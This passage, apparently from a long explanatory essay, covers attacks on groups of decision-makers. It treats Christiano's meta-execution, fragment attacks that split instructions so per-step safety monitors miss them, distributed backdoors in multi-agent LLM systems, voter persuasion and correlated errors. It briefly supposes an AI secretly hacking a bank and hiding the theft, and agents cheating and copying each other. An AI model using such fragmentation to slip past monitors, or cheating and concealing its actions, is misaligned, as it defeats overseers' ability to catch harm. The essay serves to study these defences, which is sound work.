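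Attackers can run the same tests, because most blockchain software is public. A fix can also show them where the bug was, as on Ethereum. On Cardano, a working example was public on the test network a day before the attack. In both cases the attacker struck while many nodes still lacked the fix.

Some protection therefore has to work while the system is running. Andresen suggested that a node raise an alarm when it sees a long competing chain, so that miners and others can suspend payments. Another suggestion after the Bitcoin split was that exchanges and merchants run new software behind a node with the version most of the network uses. An exchange could go further and pay out only when two different programs agree on the state of the ledger. This would make the exchange much harder to cheat during a split, but anyone who found an input on which the programs disagreed could stop its withdrawals.

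## Dividing an input so that no member sees the whole

The blockchain nodes in the last section each received the whole transaction, but many groups give each member only part of the work. A law firm gives each of ten juniors a box of documents, and a manager program gives each language-model agent a subtask. Division can protect the group, because a text that would manipulate someone who read all of it may have no effect on someone who sees only a few words. It also exposes the group to attacks that are spread across its members. If bank clerks report large cash deposits, a customer can deposit a small sum at each of ten branches, and every clerk will correctly let it through.

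The case for division as a defence rests almost entirely on argument, as do the main objections to it. The experiments are recent and test the narrower question of whether monitors that check pieces one at a time can catch harm that appears only when the pieces are combined.

### Security amplification

Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways an agent that usually behaves well can fail. It may fail at random, say on one day in a million. Combining several copies helps here, because two copies are very unlikely to fail on the same day. But there may also be particular inputs on which the agent always fails. Extra copies don't help with these, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy.

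Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, since bad inputs matter little if nobody can find them. He worries that people have weaknesses a clever input can exploit, and that an AI system that learns to imitate people, or to win their approval, will probably inherit them. His plan is to start with human judgement, combine many copies of it into a more secure group, train a faster AI system to imitate the group, and then build the next group from copies of that system.

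Each round should multiply the difficulty of an attack. If every round doubled it, 20 rounds would make an attack about a million times harder, compared with only 21 times harder if every round just added the original difficulty again. The plan doesn't remove weaknesses that the training introduces, and it needs a fairly secure agent to begin with. Christiano expects it not to work if random inputs often make the agent fail.

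Christiano's central argument is that if the group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no piece can contain an attack. Any successful attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a copy. Christiano also proposed a way to measure complexity. The argument assumes that the group can always split a complex question into simpler ones, that the simplest pieces are safe, and that a group behaves well if all its members do. A strict group attack would violate the last assumption.

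### Meta-execution and three test cases

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for dividing a question among copies of an agent so that no copy reads the whole input or follows the whole chain of reasoning. A copy receives a short message with placeholders, such as "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", and can ask other copies about whatever [a] stands for. It might ask another copy "when did [a] happen?" The copy that answers cannot tell whether the larger question is about the Depression or the Spanish flu.

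Most copies therefore read messages that other copies have written. An attacker controls the original input but not how the copies restate it, and Christiano hopes this makes an attack much harder to get through. He tried the idea on three hypothetical weaknesses.

One possible attack uses a magic phrase. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows to filter them out. In meta-execution, one copy of the agent would receive a message like "the sentence with list of words [x]", and other copies would each look at one word and answer questions about it. Together they could work out that the sentence means that somebody is not doing a certain activity, without any copy seeing the three words together. The attacker would then have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies could make this harder by varying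 their wording at random. This defence doesn't work for a common phrase such as "one more", which the copies would soon write by chance. Christiano thinks an agent that fails on such a common phrase is not secure enough to start from.

An unreasonably compelling argument persuades people whether or not its conclusion is true. Hiding individual words does not help, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. In meta-execution, a copy would judge it in outline, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. If the argument still convinces the group, one of its steps may contain a smaller misleading argument, which the group can split further, or the outline itself may be misleading. In the worst case, the argument, its outline, an outline of how the group judged that outline, and so on are all convincing, and no number of rounds would remove the problem. Christiano found it very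 hard to think of a plausible example, and doubted that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called unreasonable. But this assumes that the copies judge outlines by good standards. If they all share a mistaken rule of reasoning, they will make the same mistake at every level.

A broken intuition is a quick, badly wrong judgement that the person can neither explain nor divide into steps. An attacker could try to make an important decision depend on one. Christiano suggests asking about many random variants of the question, looking for reasons to distrust the judgement, and treating it as only one piece of evidence. The variants help if the error depends on details of the wording, but not if every variant causes it.

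Christiano thought the greatest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all. Even if it did, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure. He later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution cannot work on its own. He did not explain why in the note.

### Safe steps that add up to a program

Christiano offered a prize for criticisms of his approach, and one commenter argued that an attacker might control the whole group without corrupting any copy. The argument uses a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. At each step, it looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies what to write, which state to enter and whether to move the head left or right. With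 enough time and tape, a machine of this kind can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A system that can imitate any Turing machine is called Turing complete.

A line of clerks could do the same job. Each clerk receives one symbol and one state, looks up the rule and passes the result on. Each clerk's work is correct and harmless, and none of them knows what the calculation is for. If the table of rules also comes from the input, whoever wrote the input decides what the clerks calculate. The commenter pointed out that meta-execution can work like this, with one placeholder for the contents of the tape and another for the position of the head. An input could then act as a program and make the group produce an answer the attacker chose. If each copy's task is only to do its own small step correctly, this would be a strict group attack.

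The commenter acknowledged that a group need not treat its input as a program just because the procedure allows it. A group checking a contract, for example, has no obvious reason to run the contract. But the commenter suspected that any group that can answer general questions would have the ability to run its input as a program somewhere, because systems acquire this ability easily. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that unexpectedly has the ability, supports this point and adds that it often leads to serious security problems.

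The commenter also compared the attack with return-oriented programming, a way of attacking ordinary software. Attackers used to put their own code into a program's memory and make the program run it. Computer companies responded with protections that stop a program from running anything stored as data. Return-oriented programming gets around these protections by using only code that is already there. The attacker supplies a list of places in the existing code, and the program runs a short piece from each place in turn. A check for foreign code finds nothing, because the attacker has added only the order in which the pieces run. The paper that introduced the technique showed that a standard library contains enough pieces to perform any computation.

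The comparison is loose in two ways. The software attacker first needs a bug that lets them control which code runs next, and a group of sound members may have no equivalent. The pieces are also fragments of longer routines, which nobody designed to run separately. An older technique, return-into-libc, is closer to a strict group attack because it uses whole library functions, each of which does its normal job. Tran, Etheridge and colleagues argued that this technique can perform arbitrary computations, although security researchers had generally thought it too limited.

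A system that can run any program isn't necessarily easy to attack. Web browsers constantly run programs from strangers' websites, and this is mostly safe because the browser limits what those programs can do. Likewise, an attacker who programs a divided group gains one wrong decision if the group can only answer "approve" or "reject", but much more if it can also send money or messages.

In a discussion with Wei Dai, another critic of the approach, Christiano wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", where an aligned agent is one that tries to do what its user wants. He saw two possible remedies: requiring more than alignment from the members, or changing how the group divides its work. He gave an example of the second for the group that ends up pursuing a written description of its user's values. Its members should ask how to act when the description is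 only their best guess, rather than which behaviour the description favours. That question reminds them that the guess is about a real person, whom they can still consult.

### What members lose by seeing less

William Saunders, who also took part in the discussion of the prize, added that dividing an input can make an attack harder to detect. Designers may accept that some inputs can program the group, and hope that such inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Someone who reads a whole input might notice that it looks strange, but a member who sees only one word of it cannot. Division may therefore make each member safer but the group less safe.

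Wei Dai objected that dividing an input also destroys understanding. A translator can turn a French sentence into English without being able to explain how, because the skill comes from long experience with whole sentences. If each member sees only one word, the group cannot use that skill. Wei Dai argued that people rely on the same kind of knowledge to work out what a request means and what would help the person who made it. A group whose members see only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss that a sentence was ambiguous.

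Christiano had already accepted that dividing the work would make the group lose some abilities, but he proposed it anyway. A group that no longer knows French can consult a dictionary or learn from people who do. Wei Dai answered that such a group might have no advantage over an AI system that learned directly from the same sources. Learning from human experts would also bring back the original problem, because a question large enough to draw on everything an expert understands can also carry an attack on the expert, while a small one draws on only part of that knowledge.

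Christiano also argued that misunderstanding is less dangerous than disloyalty. Wei Dai had imagined a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by secretly hacking into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. It would instead be a failure of corrigibility if, for instance, the system hid the theft because it expected the user to object. He hoped that a system that stayed open to correction could recover from honest mistakes.

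This reply is more convincing for accidents than for attacks. Someone who knows that a group takes requests too literally can write a request that exploits the habit, even if the group is loyal. Correction may also come too late if the group has already sent a payment.

### Experiments with divided content

There is very little direct evidence about meta-execution. Christiano experimented with it in a programming project for part of a summer and became more optimistic about its security, but he reported no measurements. Recent experiments on teams of AI agents are more relevant to Saunders's point, because they compare monitors that see one message or step at a time with monitors that see more.

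*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues about online content that attacks AI agents, describes "compositional fragment traps". An attacker splits a harmful instruction across web pages, emails, calendar notes and other sources. Each part passes a safety filter, and the instruction appears only when several agents combine what they have read. The paper calls this threat "currently more hypothetical". Its supporting evidence comes from models that were not intact, because somebody had planted hidden triggers in them.

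The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes a similar attack on a single model that screens job applications. An applicant scatters parts of an instruction across a résumé, and the model puts them together and follows the instruction. Splitting the instruction only helps the attacker get past inspection, since the attack still has to fool the model.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a strict group attack. The attacker is an ordinary employee who sends only one routine-sounding request. A planning model divides the request into three subtasks, and safety classifiers check each subtask separately. In one case, the employee asked for customer account data to be put on a cloud dashboard so board members could see it on their own devices. Extracting records, reformatting them and publishing a dashboard are all routine steps,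 but together they would send personal data outside the company without the required agreement.

Ahad and colleagues tested 14 such requests. All 42 subtasks passed the two classifiers that acted as gatekeepers, and 10 of the 14 plans counted as confirmed violations of company policy. The agents were simulations, so no real data moved. A weaker planning model produced five confirmed violations but failed to produce a plan for five of the requests, so its rate among completed plans was 56%, compared with 71% for the stronger model. The researchers conclude that better planners make the problem worse, but the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

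Division does not fully explain these failures, because the input filter received each request whole and still passed all 14. The gatekeepers were general-purpose content filters, and a more suitable checker might have detected a problem in the individual subtasks. When a language model scored each subtask separately against the policy, it gave at least one of them 4 out of 5, the level that counted as a violation, in 12 of the 14 cases. But it also raised false alarms on 5 of 14 versions of the requests rewritten to comply with the policy.

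As a defence, Ahad and colleagues propose a second model that reads the whole plan before any agent starts work. They report that this model, combined with rules that track where data goes, caught all ten confirmed attacks. But a case counted as confirmed only if the model had already judged the plan unsafe, so the model could not have missed any. The data-tracking rules flagged nine of the ten plans when used alone, which is a better test. Neither method flagged any of eight harmless plans.

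### How much a single piece gives away

Saunders's point has a mathematical version in Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*. Suppose a monitor sees one fragment at a time. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probability that an attack fragment has some feature the monitor can see and the probability that a harmless fragment has it, taken over all possible features. Then, for any monitor,

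$$\text{share of attack fragments flagged} - \text{share of harmless fragments flagged} \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the monitor flags 5% of harmless fragments, it can flag at most 10% of attack fragments, however capable it is. It can exceed this limit only if it is given information beyond the individual fragment. The limit applies to each fragment separately, so an attack that needs many fragments may give the monitor more chances to detect it. Most of the experiments used three fragments.

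The limit is only a problem if attackers can make $\varepsilon$ small, and cutting an attack into pieces isn't enough to do this. Hu and Wang tested an existing detector by how often it ranked an attack fragment as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 82% to 84% when the attack was only cut into pieces, because the pieces still contained suspicious traces. When each piece looked like ordinary text, it scored about 50%. Joining the pieces into one long text did not help. A detector that looked for pieces that fit together into a single object scored 100%.

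In full runs with four language models, the disguised attack succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time against monitors that checked single steps. The attack never succeeded in 50 runs per model when a checker decoded and read the assembled result. But the researchers had given this checker the family of encodings the attack used, so its perfect score is a best case.

The attacker chose the fragments that the agents passed on, so these were not strict group attacks. But the monitors stayed sound if their only task was to judge single fragments, much like the reviewers who voted on separate checks and never on the whole program.

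*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker even more control. The attacker had tampered with some of the agents' tools and ran an outside program that assembled the fragments after the agents had finished. Fragments appeared in 981 runs, and the attack succeeded in 428 of them. Success rates ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model.

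The researchers then measured how much a detector gains from seeing more of a run. The original fragments were encrypted and looked very different from ordinary text. For a harder test, the researchers replaced them in the records with fragments made of ordinary English words. They also tried withholding the length of the text, because fragments made a tool's output longer. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught, with false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments:

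| Fragments | Length of text | Detector sees one step | Detector sees the run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | available | 100% | 99.3% |
| Encrypted | withheld | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary words | available | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary words | withheld | 30.4% | 44.4% |

Seeing more of the run helped most when a single step revealed little about the attack, as Saunders's argument would predict. Even then, the detector missed more than half of the attacks. When the fragments were ordinary words but their length was still a clue, the detector that saw less of the run did better. A wider view is therefore useful only if the detector can recognize signs of an attack in it.

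Random routing can also make a divided attack harder. In the attack that Arif and colleagues studied, the system cuts a query into segments and sends each to an agent partly at random. If each of ten agents were equally likely to receive a segment, the one with the trigger phrase would reach the compromised agent one time in ten. But an attacker who could send the query 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

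### Adding a member that sees everything

The obvious remedy is to add a checker that reads the assembled whole. The checker needs to understand what it reads, since some of Hu and Wang's monitors saw the complete record but missed the attack because its content was encoded. Adding a checker also brings back the risk Christiano wanted to remove, because a member can now receive a complete magic phrase or misleading argument.

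Allowing the checker only to stop the group would reduce this risk. An attacker who fooled it into raising no alarm would still have to get a harmful result out of the divided members, and one who made it raise false alarms could block the group's work but not choose its decision. This limit suits a group that can wait for a person to investigate an alarm. It is much less suitable where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the flight computers in the last section.

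## Choosing what each member learns, and when

Even when members all vote on the same undivided question, they may depend on someone else for their evidence. A prosecutor chooses which tests a jury hears about, and a chief executive decides which reports the board reads. Someone in this position can often steer a vote without lying, sometimes just by telling every member the whole truth before the vote instead of after it.

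### A vote that the truth makes worse

Suppose a council has one member from each of three districts and must decide whether to build a waste plant. A survey will determine which district has to host it, and all three are equally likely to be chosen. The plant would leave the host district worse off by 3 and each of the other two better off by 1.

If the council votes before the survey, each member expects the plant to bring their district

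$$\frac{1 + 1 - 3}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

and all three vote no. If someone publishes the survey first, two members know that their districts are safe and vote yes, so the plant always passes 2 to 1. Every district is then worse off on average. Over 30 such plants, each with its own survey, a district would lose about 10.

All three members are sound if their task is to vote for what is best for their district on the facts they have. Whether the decision is wrong depends on whether it is judged before or after the survey. All three would have rejected the plant before the survey, but two of them like the result afterward. The host always loses more than the other two gain together. The members could protect themselves by voting before the survey, requiring unanimity, or making the two winners compensate the host, which would cost the winners more than they gain.

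In other cases, revealing part of the truth does harm that revealing all of it would not. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, describe a proposal that gives one of three voters a gain of 1.1 and each of the others a loss of 1. Each voter is equally likely to win. Without information, all three expect to lose 0.3 and vote no. If they know who the winner is, the two losers vote no. But a politician who wants the proposal to pass can arrange a study that identifies only one of the two losers. The other two voters then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average.

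The politician in this model doesn't need to know the facts herself. She chooses what to study, everyone sees the result, and the voters draw the correct conclusions from it.

### Voters who would agree if they knew the facts

The voters in these examples have opposing interests, but Alonso and Câmara showed that a majority can lose even when all the voters would agree if they knew the facts. Suppose three councillors judge building projects. Out of every seven, three are sound, three have a minor flaw and one has a major flaw. All three councillors would like to approve the sound projects and reject the rest, but they differ in how much they mind each flaw:

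| | Sound project | Minor flaw | Major flaw | Total if all seven pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | +4 | −1 | −20 | −11 |
| Councillor B | +4 | −5 | −6 | −9 |
| Councillor C | +4 | −1 | −2 | +7 |

With no information, A and B vote no and every project fails. Suppose the developer can choose what an inspector reports. The inspector reports "no major flaw" for all three projects with a minor flaw and one of the sound ones. A and C gain slightly from this group on average, so they approve it. The inspector reports "no minor flaw" for the project with the major flaw and the other two sound ones, and B and C approve those. Every report is true and every project passes 2 to 1, yet A and B are both much worse off than if the council had rejected everything.

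The developer succeeds by persuading a different majority each time. Alonso and Câmara proved that, in general, if a proposal needs $k$ votes and would fail without a study, at most $k-1$ voters can expect to gain from the study that suits the politician best. If $k$ voters gained, she could let a few more bad proposals through and still keep their votes, so a different study would suit her better. So under simple majority, most voters gain nothing from the politician's study, and they may lose.

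Requiring unanimity prevents this, because a report then has to persuade every voter at once. In the council example, the developer's best result would be approval of all the sound projects, 80% of those with a minor flaw, and none of those with a major one. B would break even, and A and C would each gain 9.6 over the seven projects. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, found the same pattern in a more general model, in which the sender leaves the most demanding voters indifferent and the more lenient ones gain.

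A unanimity rule may reject too many good proposals, as the earlier comparison of voting rules showed, but it also forces whoever wants approval to supply better evidence. Alonso and Câmara found that every voter prefers unanimity to any rule that requires fewer votes when voters would agree on every decision if fully informed and rank the possible situations in the same order. Voters would do even better by promising to reject anything with incomplete evidence, but that promise is hard to keep because the majority wants to approve once a fairly good report arrives.

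### Different evidence for different members

An attacker who can tell each member something different has more power than one who must tell them all the same thing. Suppose 30 of every 100 projects are good, and a voter approves a project if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. An attacker who designs one public test can make it pass all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the projects that pass are then good, so the voters approve all 60.

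With three voters and private tests, each voter's test can again pass 30 of the bad projects, but the attacker can choose different ones for each voter. A bad project needs only two votes, so the 90 favourable results can get 45 bad projects approved, for a total of 75. With 11 voters, the total rises to 85. Larger groups are easier to mislead in this way because the attacker doesn't waste favourable results on voters beyond the bare majority. If one voter has a veto, every approved project must pass that voter's test, and the total falls back to 60. This agrees with Kerman and Tenev (2024), who found that when voters are "behavioural" rather than sophisticated, public messages are best for the sender if and only if some voter has a veto.

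Sophisticated voters consider when their own vote would change the result, and an attacker can exploit this too. Suppose three voters want to choose whichever of options A and B is right. In 99% of cases, the attacker recommends the wrong option to all three. In the other 1%, the attacker recommends the right option to two voters and the wrong one to the third. The voters know all this. If the others follow their recommendations, a voter's choice matters only when the other two disagree. When the attacker has recommended A to a voter, the other two disagree only if A is right. It is therefore rational for each voter to follow the recommendation, and the group is wrong 99% of the time.

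This scheme requires the attacker to know exactly how many votes will decide the result. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, proved that an attacker does not need to know this in a large election, even if every voter also has some independent evidence. The attacker usually sends everyone the truth, but on rare occasions sends nearly everyone an empty message and a few people the opposite of the truth. Close votes are most likely on those occasions. A voter whose message favours A therefore reasons that if her vote matters, the message is probably false, and she votes for B. Since everyone usually receives the same true message, nearly everyone usually votes against it.

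Heese and Lauermann calculated that a related scheme could make a group of 11 voters choose a fixed option with a probability of 93%. In another example, it worked almost every time on 199 voters, even though 40% of them ignored when their vote would matter. But the result depends on what voters expect of each other, and the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the majority chooses correctly. Members of a small committee might also compare their messages, which the model does not allow. Private tests that mislead ordinary voters are probably the more practical danger.

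### Other sources and broken promises

One reply to these results is that real voters can look things up. This helps against partial truths, since the voters in Alonso and Câmara's three-voter example would reject the proposal if they found out who the winner was. But looking things up makes the waste plant more likely to pass, because in that example the harm comes from voters knowing the full truth. Heese and Lauermann's voters have their own information and can still be manipulated. *Troll Farms* (2024) studies a sender who replaces some of what voters would have learned with messages that look similar but contain no information. Its main results hold even when voters have some sources the sender cannot imitate.

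Another reply is that the attacker may not keep to the announced plan. A politician who sees an unwelcome result could hide it, and voters who expect this would trust her less. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers a sender who already knows the facts, makes no promises, and can disclose only what others can verify. Such a sender can do as well as one bound by a promise if the promised plan never leaves the sender worse off than full disclosure would. The politician in the three-voter example would meet this condition, because full disclosure would always defeat her proposal. Heese and Lauermann also found that when the electorate is large, their scheme needs only a small chance that the sender is bound by the plan.

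### Facts that nobody mentions

Members who can talk to each other could in principle undo a misleading distribution of evidence by pooling what they know. Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile if members can identify the best option only by pooling their information.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes and four negative ones. B and C each had four positive and four negative. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In others, the four members together had all of it, but each learned only two of A's positive attributes and all four of A's negative ones, along with all four of B's positive attributes and only one of B's negative ones.

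| | Share of members who preferred A before discussion | Share of groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 83% of 18 groups |
| Facts distributed to favour B | 25% | 24% of 21 groups |
| Facts distributed to favour B for some members and C for others | 21% | 12% of 17 groups |

Like an attacker, the experimenters changed only who received which true facts. Discussion did not undo the effect, even though participants knew that the others might have different information. Where the facts favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. Across both sets of groups with divided facts, seven groups chose A, and each of them happened to start with at least two members who preferred A.

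Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by how facts enter a conversation. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists information overload as another cause. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talk much more about common facts than unique ones and solve hidden profiles significantly less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

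Language models do the same. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that one town has a bridge and hotels with supplies, and another has a tunnel and shelter. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two have the clues that the tunnel is blocked. The right choice is a hill that looks worse from the facts they all share.

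On average, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, made of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, scored 67.1%. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better. But in the study, models that did well on their own did not reliably do well in a group.

Further tests on smaller sets of tasks showed that the agents could use the facts once they had them:

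| Change | Tasks | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask agents to share everything | 3 | GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Add every agent's facts to its first message | 18 | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% |
| Exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then vote | 18 | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Make one of four agents argue against the others | 3 | GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% |
| Make one of four agents argue against the others | 3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% |

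Forcing agents to disclose their facts worked far better than asking them to. A designated dissenter helped one model and badly hurt another. Full disclosure is easy when each agent has a few short clues, but it would be much harder if each had read thousands of pages and did not know which lines mattered.

These members are sound if their only task is to vote sensibly on what they know. If they are also supposed to tell the others what they know, they fail to do so, and the attack exploits a weakness most of them share.

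### Who sees whose opinion

An attacker can control which members hear each other's opinions without altering any facts. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), using a game with two parties of 12 players each. A party needed 60% of the votes to win. Players earned the most if their own party won, a quarter as much if the other party won, and nothing if neither did. For four minutes, they could change their intended vote while watching a poll of six other players.

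Even if both parties have equal influence, one can use it more efficiently. Each of the 24 players appears in six polls, so each party has 72 places to fill. Suppose 18 players see four yellow players and two purple ones, and the other six, all purple themselves, see only purple players. Yellow fills $18 \times 4 = 72$ places and purple fills $18 \times 2 + 6 \times 6 = 72$. Yet three-quarters of the players think yellow is winning, because purple has wasted half of its places on the six purple players.

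Stewart and colleagues measure the advantage with a score for each player. If $\Delta_i$ is the share of player $i$'s poll that belongs to the player's own party, the score is

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge 1/2 \\ -(1-\Delta_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The influence gap is one party's average score minus the other's. In the example, every yellow player scores 2/3. Six purple players score −2/3 and six score 1, for an average of 1/6, so the gap is 1/2. The researchers used the same gap in their experiment.

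The experiments involved 2,520 people. The favoured party received 57% of the votes on average, and up to 67% in a single game, although the two parties had the same size, pay and total influence. When both parties' members mostly saw their own side, neither party gained an advantage, but the share of games with a winner fell from 55% to 15%. The researchers also ran games with automated players that never changed their votes, which is a different threat because the attacker controls some of the voters. This was less effective, giving the favoured party 53% of the votes on average.

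Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in real networks, including six of the eight European legislative chambers they examined. They inferred who influences whom from which members sponsored bills together, so this is weak evidence that the gaps changed any votes. A small group can defend itself simply by showing every member everyone's intentions, or a fair sample of them, which leaves no gap to exploit.

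### Who speaks first

When members vote aloud one after another, the early votes become evidence for the later members. Suppose an urn contains either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red, with equal probability. Each member privately draws one ball, puts it back and announces a guess about the majority color. A single draw matches that color two-thirds of the time.

1. The first member goes by their own ball, so the guess reveals its colour.
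2. The second member does the same. If their ball disagrees with the first guess, the evidence is even, and they can reasonably go by their own ball.
3. If the first two guesses agree, the third member should follow them whatever they drew. Two red balls and one blue still make the mostly red urn twice as likely as the other.
4. The fourth member learns nothing from the third guess, because the third member would have made it anyway. So the fourth is in the same position and follows too, as does everyone after that.

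This is an information cascade. The first two members are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split, the evidence is even again and the next two members start afresh. A cascade, once it forms, is therefore wrong with probability

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

however large the group is. If 51 members each voted secretly on their own ball, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

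A chair who can guess what members privately believe may succeed much more often than this one time in five. If nine of 11 members drew the right colour and the chair has the other two speak first, all 11 vote for the wrong urn. Every member has reasoned correctly from what they knew, so the attack is strict if their task was to do so. The attack depends on members thinking the order is random. If they knew the chair had chosen it, they would give the first two guesses less weight. This chair's power comes from ordering the speakers, rather than the options as in the earlier voting cycles.

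Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), using two urns like these. People in groups of six guessed in random order and were paid for each correct guess. Cascades formed in about seven out of ten rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. People did not always follow the others, and someone who trusts their own ball more than the theory predicts gives everyone after them new information.

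Secret, simultaneous votes prevent cascades, but members who never talk cannot solve a hidden profile. A group can avoid both problems by sharing facts before opinions. Each member writes down what they know and how they would vote, and everyone reads all the facts before the discussion begins. In the urn example, there would be no cascade if each member reported the colour of their ball instead of a guess.

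### Conformity among language models

Systems in which language models debate a question rely on the models' willingness to change their answers, which can also spread mistakes. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) summarise earlier studies in which models tended to adopt the majority's opinion whether or not their own first answer was right. More rounds of discussion and a larger majority made this more likely. Li and colleagues may have seen the same effect in GPT-4.1 groups, which chose correctly 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds but only 13.3% after 20. The comparison used only three tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

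Most of the security experiments plant a malicious agent, so they are evidence about a different threat. Cui and Du inject instructions into a few agents and make each pose as several, so that the remaining agents appear outnumbered. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies one agent that reads the opinions of five others before it answers. The researchers told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models stayed fairly accurate with one or two such agents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. One model scored below 10% when all five argued for the wrong answer. A single malicious agent also did more harm when its arguments were longer.

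In that experiment, the agent that gives the final answer is misled but not taken over. An outsider might create similar pressure with an input that causes three of its five advisers to make honest mistakes. But honest mistakes may be less persuasive than arguments written to deceive, so Ko and colleagues' figures don't show how well this would work.

One of Christiano's worries was that behaviour, like answers, could spread through a group. Suppose one agent cheats to get credit for a task without doing it properly, and its teammates copy it. An attacker could start this by hijacking the first agent, or just by setting a task that tempts it to cheat. Even the second attack isn't strict, because every agent that copies the cheat breaks its own instructions.

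## Errors that members share

An attacker who cannot influence what members vote on, what they receive or whom they hear can still look for a single input that fools most of them. How hard this is depends on how often members fail on the same inputs. Engineers began measuring these shared failures in the 1980s.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and the system follows the majority of the programs. It describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A mistake in one program would only stop trains, so safety depended on the two programs rarely making a mistake together.

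### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, argued that we should expect shared errors because some inputs are harder than others. Let $d(x)$ be the share of all programs that people might write from one specification that fail on input $x$. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability $E[d]$, the average of $d$ over the inputs that occur in ordinary use.

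Now choose two programs separately. On a particular input, both fail with probability $d(x)^2$, because the choice of the first has no effect on the choice of the second. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d^2] = E[d]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The first term on the right, $E[d]^2$, is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of $d$, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors never met and shared no training or habits.

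Suppose that half of all programs fail on 2% of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. The majority of three programs fails on an input with probability $3d^2 - 2d^3$, which is one half when $d$ is one half:

| | If errors were independent | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| The majority of three fails | 0.03% | 1% |

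On a hard input, each program is no more accurate than a coin toss, and a majority vote of three, five or 101 programs is no better. The group fails 1% of the time in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the hard inputs can make it fail half the time.

That half is an average over all the groups someone might build. A finished group of programs normally gives the same output for the same input, so a given input either defeats it or doesn't. If the hard inputs expose unrelated mistakes, each one gives the attacker another chance, but if they all expose the same mistake, the group fails on all of them or none.

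As in the jury theorem, extra members help on inputs where $d$ is below one half and do harm where it is above:

| Share of programs that fail on the input | Group of 3 fails | Group of 5 fails | Group of 9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

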